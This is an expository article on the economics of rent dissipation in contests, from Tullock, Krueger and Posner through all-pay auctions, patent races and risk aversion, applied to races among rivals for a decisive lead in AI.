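# Rent Dissipation in Winner-Take-All Contests for Decisive Technological Advantage

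## What a contest for a prize is, and what it means to dissipate one

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each rival's spending raises its chance of winning and no rival gets its spending back. Lobbying for an import licence fits this definition, and lawsuits, election campaigns and patent races roughly fit it too. An ordinary auction does not, because the losing bidders keep their money. The winner of a contest takes a prize, also called a rent, which is a benefit that ordinary market competition would not provide. Rent dissipation is the using up of the prize's value by rivals' spending to win it.

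Economists developed this theory to study tariffs and monopolies. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to a much bigger prize, a technological lead so large that nobody could catch or resist whoever held it. The reasoning is easier to follow in its original setting, which is also the source of several assumptions that matter later.

### Thieves, monopolists and import licences

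The idea began with a puzzle about monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and economists counted those lost trades as the loss to society. The extra money paid by the remaining customers was a transfer from them to the monopolist. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated the loss for the United States at about a tenth of one per cent of national product, which seemed far too little to justify economists' dislike of monopoly.

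Gordon Tullock argued in a 1967 article on the welfare costs of tariffs, monopolies and theft that a transfer uses up resources if people can compete for it. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, illustrated the argument with a firm that would earn a monopoly profit of $100 without its competitors and can force them out by spending $99. If it does, the firm is $1 better off and its customers are $100 worse off, while $99 of resources has gone into building a barrier to competition.

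Theft illustrates the same point without the economics of pricing. Stealing $100 only transfers it, but thieves use time and tools to steal it and householders spend money on locks. Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking* that would-be thieves use up their resources before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the loss comes before the theft, and the theft itself does not change total income. According to Econlib, an online economics library, people keep turning to theft until the next thief would do about as well washing dishes. That marginal thief's effort is worth as much as what he steals, so he has no gain to offset his victim's loss.

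Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) gave the activity its name. Her example was import licences. When a government hands out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm can rationally build capacity it has no use for, because the extra plant brings extra licences. She estimated that all such rents in India in 1964 were worth 7.3 per cent of national income, and that import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 were worth about 15 per cent of national product. These figures are much larger than Harberger's, but they estimate the value of the prizes, and nobody had measured what people spent to get them.

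Krueger used a model to infer the waste from the value of the prize. In the model, workers leave farming to seek licences until the average return from trading and licence-seeking together equals the farm wage. The labour wasted on seeking licences is then worth as much as the rents. She noted that this inference holds "if one believes that there is competition for the rents."

The legal scholar Richard Posner made the condition an explicit assumption in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974 draft, published 1975). He assumed that firms compete to become monopolists just as they compete in any other business, so the expected profit from trying is zero. He also assumed that each additional unit of effort costs no more than the last, since otherwise part of the spending would be a windfall to suppliers. Together, these assumptions imply that the rivals use up resources worth as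 much as the prize. In his example, ten firms with equal chances pursue a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner looks very profitable because it gains $900,000 after its spending, while the other nine get nothing for theirs. Posner thought the costs of obtaining monopolies had escaped notice because most of them were spent on failed attempts, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns and rejected applications for bank charters.

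Applying the assumption to Harberger's figures raises the estimated cost of monopoly in American manufacturing from 0.1 per cent of national product to about 3.4 per cent. Posner did not trust that estimate because Harberger had identified monopolies by their high profits, and under Posner's theory a firm has typically spent those profits on gaining its monopoly.

Hillman and Long note that Tullock, Krueger and Posner all assumed full dissipation in their early estimates of waste. Tullock later doubted this assumption because observable lobbying looks small compared with the value of the privileges governments give away. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) recounts that when economists began to model rivals who take one another's moves into account, they also mostly found that spending fell short of the prize.

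### The terms, with numbers

The value of the prize to a contestant, V, is the difference between winning and losing, which may not equal everything the winner ends up with. The dissipation ratio is the contestants' total outlay divided by V. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) likewise defines dissipation as total effort relative to the winner's prize. In Posner's example, ten firms each spend $100,000 competing for a $1 million prize, so the ratio is 1. If each had spent $60,000, the ratio would have been 0.6.

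The expected value of a gamble is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Each of Posner's ten firms has a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million. That chance has an expected value of $100,000, and the firm spends $100,000 to get it, so its expected gain is zero. If each firm spent only $60,000, it would expect to gain $40,000, and $400,000 of the prize would remain after subtracting what all ten spent.

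To predict which of these outcomes will occur, economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices such that no rival could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Suppose that in Posner's example a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and that one of the ten firms halves its outlay to $50,000. Total spending drops to $950,000 and the firm's chance drops from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. That chance is worth about $52,600, so the firm now expects to gain about $2,600, where before it expected to gain nothing. It has a reason to cut back, as does every other firm. So full dissipation is not an equilibrium under this rule with ten rivals and no newcomers, though it may be under a different rule for turning outlays into chances. Hillman and Long point out that rivals in a Nash equilibrium do not spend more than the prize is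 worth, and that overspending requires some emotional or irrational impulse.

Posner specified that his ten firms spend $100,000 each if they are risk-neutral. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a gamble and its average result for certain, while a risk-averse person prefers the certain sum. For someone who owns $100, a coin toss that adds or takes away $50 leaves $100 on average, so a risk-neutral owner would not mind it. An owner with logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of wealth is equally welcome, would find the toss as good as having $86.60 for certain, and so would pay up to $13.40 to avoid it.

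Every contest with one winner is a gamble of this sort, usually at worse odds. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) finds that when the largest outlay wins, risk-neutral rivals together spend the prize's full value on average, however few they are, while risk-averse rivals spend less. Krueger's calculation also assumes risk neutrality, which is fairly harmless for a large importer seeking many licences but much less so for a rival that stakes everything it has on one attempt.

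### The prize in a race for AI

A decisive technological advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch or resist its holder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "decisive strategic advantage", a stronger version that requires enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive always depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today, and adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. For AI, the relevant opposition is whoever comes second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that a very advanced system could be decisive against rivals who have only today's AI, but might not be against rivals one step behind.

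The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but it is far larger than the resources of one planet. Someone with an unassailable lead on Earth might also decide who uses everything beyond it. If so, the prize in an AI race is larger than any market or country.

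Whether a lead in AI would be decisive is contested, but in the theory of contests, what rivals spend depends first on what they believe about the prize. Hillman and Long observe that people will waste resources on seeking privileges as long as they believe privileges are available. A government that thinks second place means permanent subjection will spend accordingly, even if it is mistaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which fear of a decisive lead pushes otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

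A race to be first can have the same mathematics as a lobbying campaign, even though the racers are trying to reach something rather than persuade anyone. If laboratories are looking for a discovery that may turn up at any moment, and doubling a laboratory's spending doubles its rate of promising attempts, then each laboratory's chance of being first is its share of the total spending. This is the rule in the test of Posner's firms above, and it is the simplest case of the standard contest model, named after Tullock. *Optimal Sequential Contests* draws the connection for patent races, which are strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest when the firms are patient, meaning that they do not mind when the prize arrives.

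Models of AI races use the same kind of function with different inputs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the leading country has a capability advantage Δ, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. If neither country races, the leader wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). An advantage equal to σ gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning, and an advantage of 3σ gives it 95 per cent. As σ approaches zero, even a tiny lead makes winning almost certain. If no disaster occurs, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − W, so W corresponds to the prize V. The race is winner-take-all when W is 1. A smaller W leaves the loser with more, so there is less to gain by winning.

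### Spending that leaves something behind

The dissipation ratio can mislead in research contests because it counts all outlays alike. A lobbyist's dinner does little except change who gets the licence, but research also produces knowledge. Posner had already met this problem with American airlines. A regulator kept fares above cost, and the airlines competed for passengers with better service until their costs had risen to meet the fares. The profit was gone, but only part of the outlay was wasted, because passengers got the better service. Posner reasoned that they valued it at less than it cost, since otherwise the airlines would have provided it without the regulation.

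Patents are a harder case. In *The Rent-Seeking Society*, Tullock (2005) imagines an invention worth $1 million to whoever patents it, with ten problems left to solve at $100,000 each. Company A solves all ten and gets the patent. By then, Companies B and C have each spent $800,000 secretly solving eight of the same problems. The three companies spend $2.6 million in total, or 2.6 times the value of the patent, and $1.6 million of that went to solving problems that Company A was solving anyway.

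Firms that foresee this will delay their research. If each expects a one-in-three chance of winning, the patent is worth about $333,000 to it in advance, so it will wait until scientists elsewhere have solved all but three of the problems. The three firms then spend $900,000 in total, $600,000 of it on duplicated work, and the invention arrives later than it might have. Competition for a prize can therefore make research too slow as well as too expensive. Tullock still favoured patents, and he declined to call ordinary commercial rivalry rent seeking, since competition has benefits as well as costs.

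AI development is at least partly productive in this sense. *Search Contests* (2026) gives the example of laboratories tuning their model architectures, where beating rivals matters but earnings also depend on the quality of what each firm finds, and several firms can profit. Sabotage is at the other extreme because it improves the attacker's odds by destroying something, so the world loses more than the attacker spends. *Against racing to AGI* expects states to consider sabotage if they fear subjection by a rival's AI.

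### What remains to be worked out

Posner assumed how much rivals spend, and the ten-firm test shows that his assumption can fail even for the risk-neutral firms he had in mind. A better answer has to account for the number of rivals, how sharply a rival's odds of winning rise when it outspends the others, and attitudes to risk, which matter more as the stake grows relative to a rival's wealth.

*Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the classic Tullock contest, where each unit of effort costs the same, the dissipation ratio does not depend on the size of the prize, V. If the prize doubles, the rivals double their outlays, but only until they run out of money. Suppose that two rivals own $1 trillion each and compete for something they value at $1,000 trillion. If both stake everything, the ratio is 0.002, which counts as almost no dissipation even though neither has anything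 left to spend. They can still raise their chances by taking risks with the prize itself, for example by skipping the precautions that keep a powerful new technology from destroying what everyone is competing for.

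## How much risk-neutral rivals spend

Each of Posner's ten firms would do better by cutting back, so together they will spend less than the full $1 million. How much less depends mainly on how spending affects the chance of winning. The two standard rules are the Tullock contest, in which spending more improves a firm's odds but doesn't guarantee a win, and the all-pay auction, in which the biggest spender always wins. Suppose, to begin with, that the rivals are risk-neutral, value the prize equally, choose their spending at the same time and can afford whatever they choose.

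### The Tullock contest

In his 1980 essay *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, Gordon Tullock proposed that a rival's chance of winning equals its outlay raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all rivals' outlays, each raised to the same power. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. If one of two rivals spends twice as much as the other, it wins 67 per cent of the time at r = 1, 80 per cent at r = 2 and 89 per cent at r = 3. At r = 0, spending makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the slightest lead in spending is enough to win.

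Consider a rival that spends x and has a chance p of winning a prize worth V. Its expected gain is pV − x. Under Tullock's rule, one more dollar raises its chance by about r × p(1 − p)/x. The rival keeps adding dollars while each one brings in more than a dollar's worth of expected prize, so it stops when

r × p(1 − p) × V / x = 1, or x = r × p(1 − p) × V.

If n identical rivals spend the same amount, each has a chance of 1/n. Putting that in place of p gives each rival's outlay:

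x = r(n − 1)V/n².

The n rivals together spend r(n − 1)V/n, so the dissipation ratio is r(n − 1)/n. This ratio depends only on the number of rivals n and the decisiveness r, not on the prize V.

The expression p(1 − p) accounts for much of what follows. It is largest when p is one half, so a rival spends most in an even contest and little when it is almost sure to win or almost sure to lose. As more rivals join, each one's chance shrinks and so does its outlay, though the total goes up. For a prize worth 100, the formula gives these results:

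| Rivals | r | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

At r = 1, two rivals who each spend 25 have no reason to change that amount. If one spends 25, the other gains 25 on average by matching it, about 24.5 by spending 30, and about 24.4 by spending 20.

The formula fails when r exceeds n/(n − 1), because a rival's expected gain under it is then negative. This threshold is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. At r = 3, two rivals following the formula would spend 75 each, or 150 in total, for an even chance at a prize worth 100. Each would lose 25 on average. The formula's outlay is better than slightly larger or smaller ones, but spending nothing is better still. If one rival spends nothing, however, the other can win with a penny,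 and then the first has a reason to spend again.

Tullock's essay included tables of cases in which total outlays exceeded the value of the prize. These started a long argument about whether rational rivals could waste more than they were competing for. Hillman and Samet point out that Tullock himself saw that these outcomes were inconsistent with an equilibrium. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that two rivals would instead randomise their outlays.

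In one example, r is 3, the prize is worth three coins and two rivals can spend only whole coins. In equilibrium, each rival spends nothing with probability 1/7, one coin with probability 3/7 and two coins with probability 3/7. Together they spend about 2.57 coins on average, or 86 per cent of the prize. The unspent share of the prize shrinks as the coins get smaller. It is at most 2.5 per cent for a prize worth 80 coins, and it disappears if rivals can spend any amount. So for two rivals, the dissipation ratio rises with r until r reaches 2 and then stays at 1.

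With more than two rivals, some may stay out. For three rivals with r = 1.8 and a prize of 100, the formula gives spending of 40 each. The total of 120 cannot be an equilibrium because it exceeds the prize. But if two of them spend 45 each, the third would lose money on average by spending any amount, so it spends nothing. The other two are in equilibrium with each other, and total spending is 90. A very decisive contest can therefore have few active competitors even when nothing prevents others from joining.

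### When the largest outlay wins

In an all-pay auction, no pair of fixed outlays is stable. If two rivals each plan to spend 40 on a prize worth 100, either can win outright by spending 41, and the same incentive to outspend the other exists at every equal amount below 100. At 100 each, both would pay the full value of the prize for half a chance of winning it, so either would rather drop out. Unequal outlays are also unstable. The lower spender loses, so it should spend nothing. The higher spender should then cut its outlay to almost nothing, which lets the first win cheaply by returning.

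Hillman and Samet show that the rivals can still reach an equilibrium if each makes its outlay unpredictable. Let F(x) be the probability that a rival spends no more than x. Someone who spends x wins if all n − 1 others spend less, which happens with probability F(x)^(n−1). The expected gain from spending x is therefore

F(x)^(n−1) × V − x.

A rival will randomise among several amounts only if they are all equally good, since otherwise it would pick the best one every time. One of the amounts in use is zero, and spending zero gains nothing. Every other amount in use must therefore also gain nothing on average, so F(x)^(n−1) × V = x, and

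F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for outlays between 0 and V.

For two rivals and a prize of 100, this means that each picks an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and spends 50 on average. With ten rivals, each spends less than 1 about 60 per cent of the time and more than 50 about 7 per cent of the time, and its average outlay is 10. Rivals only need to be unable to predict one another's spending; they need not literally choose at random.

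The averages add up to 100 in both cases, and they would for any number of rivals. Hillman and Samet prove this by calculating each rival's average outlay from F. It equals V minus the area under F between 0 and V. That area is V(n − 1)/n, so each rival spends V/n on average, and all n together spend V. The same result follows more quickly from the fact that every rival's expected gain is zero. Somebody always wins the prize, so the rivals' combined expected gain is V minus their average total spending. This must also be zero, so their average total spending is V.

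Hillman and Samet's result is much stronger than Posner's because it requires only two rivals, whereas he needed free entry to bring expected profits down to zero. They had in mind industries where connections or incumbency keep most outsiders from competing, so a critic could reasonably say that the assumption of open competition was false. Their result also holds if some potential rivals stay out, because as long as at least two compete, their combined spending equals the full value of the prize on average.

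A war of attrition leads to the same total spending. Rivals keep spending until all but one have given up, and the winner needs to spend only as much as the last rival to quit. Unlike a bidder in an all-pay auction, a rival in a war of attrition can end up spending more than the prize is worth, because the money it has already spent is gone and the prize is still worth the cost of holding out a little longer.

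### How often they overspend

Two bidders together often spend more than the prize is worth, although neither does so alone. If the first spends 70 on a prize of 100, their total exceeds 100 whenever the second spends more than 30, which happens 70 per cent of the time. If the first spends 20, the total exceeds 100 only 20 per cent of the time. Averaged over all the amounts the first might spend, the probability is one half. Their combined spending averages about 133 when it exceeds the value of the prize and about 67 when it does not.

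According to Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, the probability that rivals together spend more than the prize is worth falls only to 0.44 as the number of bidders grows without limit. Such overspending would therefore be common in individual contests even if every rival behaved rationally.

Under either rule, the rivals' average total spending in equilibrium cannot exceed the value of the prize, V. A rival can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so its expected gain in equilibrium cannot be negative. The rivals' combined expected gain, which equals V minus their average total spending, therefore cannot be negative either.

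The argument assumes that rivals judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that rivals who overestimate the effect of their own effort can overspend on average. The formula x = p(1 − p)V, with r = 1, suggests how. Suppose ten rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each believes its own dollars count double. Each then thinks its chance of winning is 2 in 11, when it is 1 in 10, and spends about 14.9 instead of 9. Together they spend about 149, which is more than the prize is worth.

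Overconfidence can lower spending as well as raise it. Two rivals with the same illusion would each believe they had a two-thirds chance of winning, and each would spend 22.2, compared with 25 if their beliefs were accurate. This agrees with Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's finding that more overconfidence lowers effort when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, and raises effort when it is low. In either case, overconfidence attracts more entrants.

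The argument also assumes that a rival who stays out is no worse off than before. Hillman and Samet mention a model by Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz in which the contenders have to pay for the winner's gain. Suppose that the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 50 even if it spends nothing. The difference between winning and losing, V, is then 150, and two rivals in an all-pay auction will spend 150 between them on average. The dissipation ratio is still 1, but the rivals have spent more than the winner's gain, and neither could have protected itself by staying out.

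### Letting newcomers in

At r = 1, each of n rivals expects to gain V/n², which is always positive. If entry is free, newcomers therefore keep arriving, and total spending approaches the full prize, as Posner assumed. If r is below 1, the dissipation ratio approaches only r as the number of rivals grows. At r = 0.5, even a thousand rivals would leave about half of the prize unspent.

Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, argue that people might stay out of a contest that is profitable on average because taking part has its own cost, such as setting up an office or giving up other work. They include this cost in total dissipation. In their model, potential rivals decide in turn whether to pay a fixed entry cost, and those who pay it then compete as usual.

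Suppose that the prize is 100, r is 1 and entry costs 24. Two rivals enter, since each expects to gain 25 before the entry cost. A third would reduce everyone's expected gain to about 11, which is less than the entry cost, so it stays out. The two entrants each spend 25 on competing and 24 on entry, for a total of 98. If entry costs were left out, half of the prize would appear to survive.

The result in that example does not depend much on the entry cost being close to the most that two rivals can bear. If four rivals compete at r = 1, their outlays come to 75 per cent of the prize. Cornes and Hartley calculate that entry costs bring the total to at least 91 per cent, since a lower entry cost would have attracted a fifth rival. At r = 0.5, outlays alone come to 37.5 per cent, and the total with entry costs is at least 85.5 per cent. As the cost of entry falls towards zero, the number of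 entrants grows so fast that, in the limit, their combined entry costs equal the part of the prize that outlays leave over.

Posner's conclusion therefore does hold under free entry, provided that the full cost of taking part counts as spending. *On the Direction of Innovation* describes patent-race models that apply the same reasoning to research. They assume an unlimited supply of potential entrants, and competition drives down the average value of joining the race. Where only a few organisations could ever compete, this does not happen, and their profits can persist.

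### Moving in sequence

Rivals often see what others have already committed before they choose how much to spend. With two identical rivals at r = 1, this makes no difference and each still spends a quarter of the prize, but with three or more it raises total spending. Toomas Hinnosaar solves the problem for any number of rivals in *Optimal Sequential Contests* by working backwards from the last one to move.

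When three rivals compete for a prize of 100 and choose their spending at the same time, each spends 22.2, for a total of 66.7. If they move one after another and each sees the spending so far, the first spends 35.9, the second 26.3 and the third 16.7, for a total of 78.9. The first mover spends more to discourage the other two, who cut back by less than it adds. If they cut back by more, extra spending would improve the first mover's odds and reduce the total, so it would keep spending more until this stopped being true.

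When the three rivals move in sequence, the first mover expects to gain 9.6, more than its followers' 7.0 and 4.5. Each would expect to gain 11.1 if they all moved at the same time, because their spending uses up more of the prize when they move in sequence.

Each additional rival in a sequence roughly halves the gap between total spending and the value of the prize. Four rivals in sequence together spend 91 per cent of that value, and five spend 96 per cent. It would take 24 rivals choosing at the same time to spend as much as five in sequence. Hinnosaar concludes that 5 to 10 rivals moving in sequence come very close to full dissipation, and suggests that economists found spending so far below the value of the prize partly because they had concentrated on simultaneous contests.

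In Hinnosaar's model, identical rivals each choose their spending once and cannot change it. This excludes a laboratory that announces a budget and later revises it. The result applies best to commitments that are both visible and hard to reverse, such as a finished factory. It also implies that secrecy lowers spending, since the total is smallest when no rival can observe another's spending.

### Minimum outlays and rising costs

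Some contests require a minimum outlay, which Hillman and Samet add to their all-pay auction. With two rivals, a prize of 100 and a minimum outlay of 20, each rival stays out 20 per cent of the time because it can no longer make a small attempt. Both stay out 4 per cent of the time, and then nobody gets the prize. Average total spending falls from 100 to 96. With very many rivals it falls to 80, the prize minus the minimum outlay.

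These rivals are no better off than before. With two rivals, someone wins the prize only 96 per cent of the time, so on average they together receive 96 and spend 96. The minimum reduces their spending only because it sometimes leaves the prize unclaimed.

Rivals are better off when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Posner assumed that every unit costs the same, but a firm that wants twice as many specialists may have to pay more for each. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, show that at r = 1 the dissipation ratio equals (n − 1)/n divided by the elasticity of cost, which is the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. If cost rises with the square of effort, the elasticity is 2, and two rivals together spend a quarter of the prize instead of half.

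Under other rules, rising costs can make the ratio depend on the size of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* models a contest in which a fixed fraction of contestants win, performance is effort plus luck, and cost rises with the square of effort. The ratio then grows in proportion to the prize, and the paper concludes that a large enough prize leads to overspending. But contestants can stay out at no cost, and they would do so before the ratio passed 1. The calculation therefore holds for small prizes but fails once the prize is large enough to imply overspending, much as Tullock's formula fails at high r.

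### Unequal rivals

Rivals spend less when they value the prize differently. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) find that those with low valuations tend to stay out. They use this to explain why so few groups lobby for any given favour and why those groups spend so little compared with what it is worth.

Suppose one rival values the prize at 100 and the other at 50. In a Tullock contest at r = 1, each spends p(1 − p) times its own valuation, where p is its chance of winning. This factor is the same for both, because one rival's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. The first therefore spends twice as much as the second and wins two-thirds of the time. Since p(1 − p) is 2/9, the first spends 22.2 and the second 11.1, for a total of 33.3. Two rivals who both valued the prize at 100 would have spent a total of 50.

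In the all-pay auction, the weaker rival never spends more than 50. The stronger rival can therefore win for certain by spending slightly more than 50, which guarantees it a gain of about 50, and its average gain in equilibrium is also 50. For the stronger rival to average that gain from every amount it might spend, the weaker one must stay out half the time and otherwise spend a random amount between 0 and 50. The stronger rival also spends a random amount between 0 and 50, which leaves the weaker one with an average gain of zero from any amount it might spend. On average, the stronger rival spends 25 and the weaker one 12.5, for a total of 37.5.

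In an all-pay auction, where the largest outlay wins, two rivals who both value the prize at 50 spend 50 between them on average. If one of them values it at 100 instead, the total falls to 37.5, because the other is discouraged and spends less. Spending in these contests depends at least as much on how closely the rivals are matched as on how much they value the prize.

A third rival who valued the prize at 40 would change nothing, because it would lose money on average however much it spent. If it also valued the prize at 50, the outcome would be less certain. *The all-pay auction* (1996) shows that when two or more rivals tie for the second-highest valuation, there are infinitely many equilibria, and average total spending differs between them.

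Rivals may also value the prize equally but differ in how much effective effort each dollar buys. Cornes and Hartley consider two such rivals at r = 1. If one rival's dollars buy twice as much effort as the other's, each spends 22.2 on a prize of 100 and the dissipation ratio is 0.44. If they buy ten times as much, the ratio is about 0.17.

Adding more rivals usually removes this effect, because the most efficient kind of competitor takes over and those competitors are evenly matched. But that requires more than one of them. A single clear leader can hold down total spending even in a crowded contest. Cornes and Hartley also analyse this case, with one rival better than the others and the others all alike. If the leader's dollars count double, total spending never exceeds 75 per cent of the prize, even with an unlimited number of weaker rivals. If they count tenfold, the limit is 19 per cent.

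### From lobbying to patent races

*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) proves that certain innovation races are the same game as a Tullock contest. Games that give every player the same choices and payoffs have the same equilibria, so results about one hold for the other.

In the standard patent race, a laboratory invests a lump sum at the start, which buys it a constant rate of discovery λ. Its chance of succeeding in the next month stays the same however long it has been trying, and its chance of having succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). When several laboratories search independently, each one's chance of being first is its own λ divided by the sum of all their λs. For example, a laboratory with a rate of 10 per cent a year beats a single rival with a rate of 5 per cent two times out of three.

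If a laboratory's rate of discovery is proportional to its investment raised to the power r, the laboratories' chances of winning are exactly those in Tullock's contest. Decisiveness, r, then measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to investment. Doubling that rate takes twice the budget at r = 1 and four times the budget at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, two laboratories will together spend only a quarter of what the prize is worth.

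Impatience makes the match inexact. Suppose two laboratories each have a discovery rate of 10 per cent a year and discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Each expects to receive 40 per cent of the prize's value instead of 50, as if an outsider who spent nothing took the prize one time in five. Investing more also gives impatient laboratories a benefit that lobbyists do not get, because a faster search brings the prize sooner whoever wins it.

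A Tullock contest with r = 1 can also arise when the prize goes to the best design rather than the first. Suppose that each laboratory pays for a number of independent attempts at a design, every attempt is equally likely to turn out best, and the laboratory with the best design wins a fixed prize. Each laboratory's chance of winning then equals its share of all attempts, so a laboratory that makes 30 of the 100 attempts has a 30 per cent chance.

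Second place is often worth something in real races. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) allows for imperfect patents, which let the loser earn money by imitating the winner. If winning is worth 100 and imitating is worth 40, the rivals are competing only for the difference of 60. Two laboratories at r = 1 will spend 15 each, for a total of 30, which is half of the contested 60 but 30 per cent of what the winner receives.

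The classic patent-race models assume that the rate of discovery rises at most in proportion to investment, so r cannot be greater than 1. Under this assumption, two equal laboratories that invest at the same time will together spend at most half the value of the prize, three will spend at most two-thirds, and only a large number of them will spend nearly all of it. A few laboratories would spend more than this only if research had increasing returns, for example because a research programme produces nothing until it reaches a certain size.

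### When rivals spend nearly the full value

Take "nearly the full value" to mean at least 90 per cent on average. The rivals must then be risk-neutral, judge their chances correctly, pay a constant price for each unit of effort, have enough money and not collude. At least two of them must also be closely matched. If all this holds, spending reaches 90 per cent in any of the following cases:

- The largest outlay wins for certain, there are two or more rivals, and any minimum outlay is small.
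- The rivals choose at the same time in a Tullock contest, and r(n − 1)/n is between 0.9 and 1. This takes ten rivals at r = 1, three at r = 1.35 or two at r = 1.8. For two rivals, any higher r will also do.
- At least four rivals move one after another at r = 1, and each sees what the earlier ones have spent.
- Anyone may enter, entry costs little, and those costs count as part of the spending.

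The requirement that rivals be closely matched is strict. In an all-pay auction where one rival values the prize at 100, the other must value it at 93 or more for their combined spending to reach 90. Two equal laboratories in a patent race with constant returns meet none of the four conditions, and together they spend half the prize's value.

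## How risk aversion reduces spending

Posner's ten firms each paid $100,000 for a one-in-ten chance at $1 million, which is the most a risk-neutral firm would pay. If the rivals are instead ten people who each own $200,000 and have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth adds the same utility, the most any of them would pay for that chance is about $35,600. If all ten pay that much, they spend $356,000 in total, and the dissipation ratio is 0.36, compared with 1 in Posner's example.

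Risk-averse rivals value the prize at less than its dollar amount because its last dollars go to someone who is already rich. They also feel the loss of each dollar they spend more keenly, since they will probably lose the contest and be left poorer. Both effects grow as the prize gets larger relative to a rival's wealth.

### Free entry with cautious rivals

Hillman and Katz (1984), in *Risk-Averse Rent Seekers and the Social Cost of Monopoly Power*, asked how far risk aversion undermines the practice of inferring unobserved spending from the value of the prize. Unlike Posner's firms, risk-averse people stop joining a contest while the average profit is still positive, because the risk already makes taking part no better than staying out.

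To write this down, let R be the size of the prize in money, and let u(c) be a rival's utility when it is c dollars richer than at present. Staying out gives u(0). If n identical rivals each spend x, entry stops when

(1/n) × u(R − x) + (1 − 1/n) × u(−x) = u(0).

When n is large, x is small. Losing then costs about x × u′(0), where u′(0) is the utility of one more dollar at present wealth, and winning adds about u(R) − u(0), with probability 1/n. Setting the cost equal to the expected benefit gives the total outlay:

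nx = [u(R) − u(0)] / u′(0).

For a small prize, the dissipation ratio is roughly 1 − γρ/2, where ρ is the prize divided by a rival's wealth and γ is the rival's relative risk aversion. Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra resources falls as one has more. It is 0 for a risk-neutral rival and 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2, each doubling of wealth is worth half as much as the one before. If the prize is a tenth of each rival's wealth, the ratio is about 0.95 at γ = 1 and 0.90 at γ = 2, so Posner's shortcut introduces little error when rich companies pursue modest favours.

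The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger prizes. When the prize equals a rival's wealth and γ is 2, it gives a ratio of zero, but the correct ratio is 0.5. Hillman and Katz's version has a further term, γ(γ + 1)ρ²/6, which raises the result to 1. For larger prizes, they used numerical calculation.

### The formula for a crowd

Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, replaced those calculations with an exact result. They did not assume that entry removes all gains. They started from a Nash equilibrium among identical rivals and let the number of rivals grow. The dissipation ratio approaches

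[u(R) − u(0)] / [R × u′(0)],

which is the free-entry total divided by the prize. They also confirmed that it reproduces both Hillman and Katz's approximation for small prizes and their numerical values.

The formula compares two slopes on a graph of utility against wealth. The average slope between present wealth and present wealth plus the prize is [u(R) − u(0)]/R, and the slope at present wealth is u′(0). For a risk-neutral rival, the graph is a straight line, so the slopes are equal and their ratio is 1. For a risk-averse rival, the graph flattens as wealth rises, so the average slope is lower than the slope at present wealth. A larger prize lowers the average slope further because it includes more of the flatter part of the graph.

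The formula becomes ln(1 + ρ)/ρ with logarithmic utility and 1/(1 + ρ) with a relative risk aversion of 2. The table shows total outlay in multiples of one rival's wealth.

| Prize ÷ one rival's wealth | Ratio, γ = 1 | Total outlay, γ = 1 | Ratio, γ = 2 | Total outlay, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
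| 100 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Total outlay rises with each row of the table, but the prize rises faster, so the ratio of outlay to prize falls. With logarithmic utility, making an already large prize ten times larger adds about 2.3 times one rival's wealth to total outlay.

When γ = 2, a person will pay at most p times her wealth for a chance p of winning, however large the prize. If a thousand equally wealthy people each have one chance in a thousand, each pays at most a thousandth of what she owns, so together they spend at most one person's fortune. Thousands of such rivals competing for a prize a hundred times larger than each rival's fortune would together spend slightly less than one fortune.

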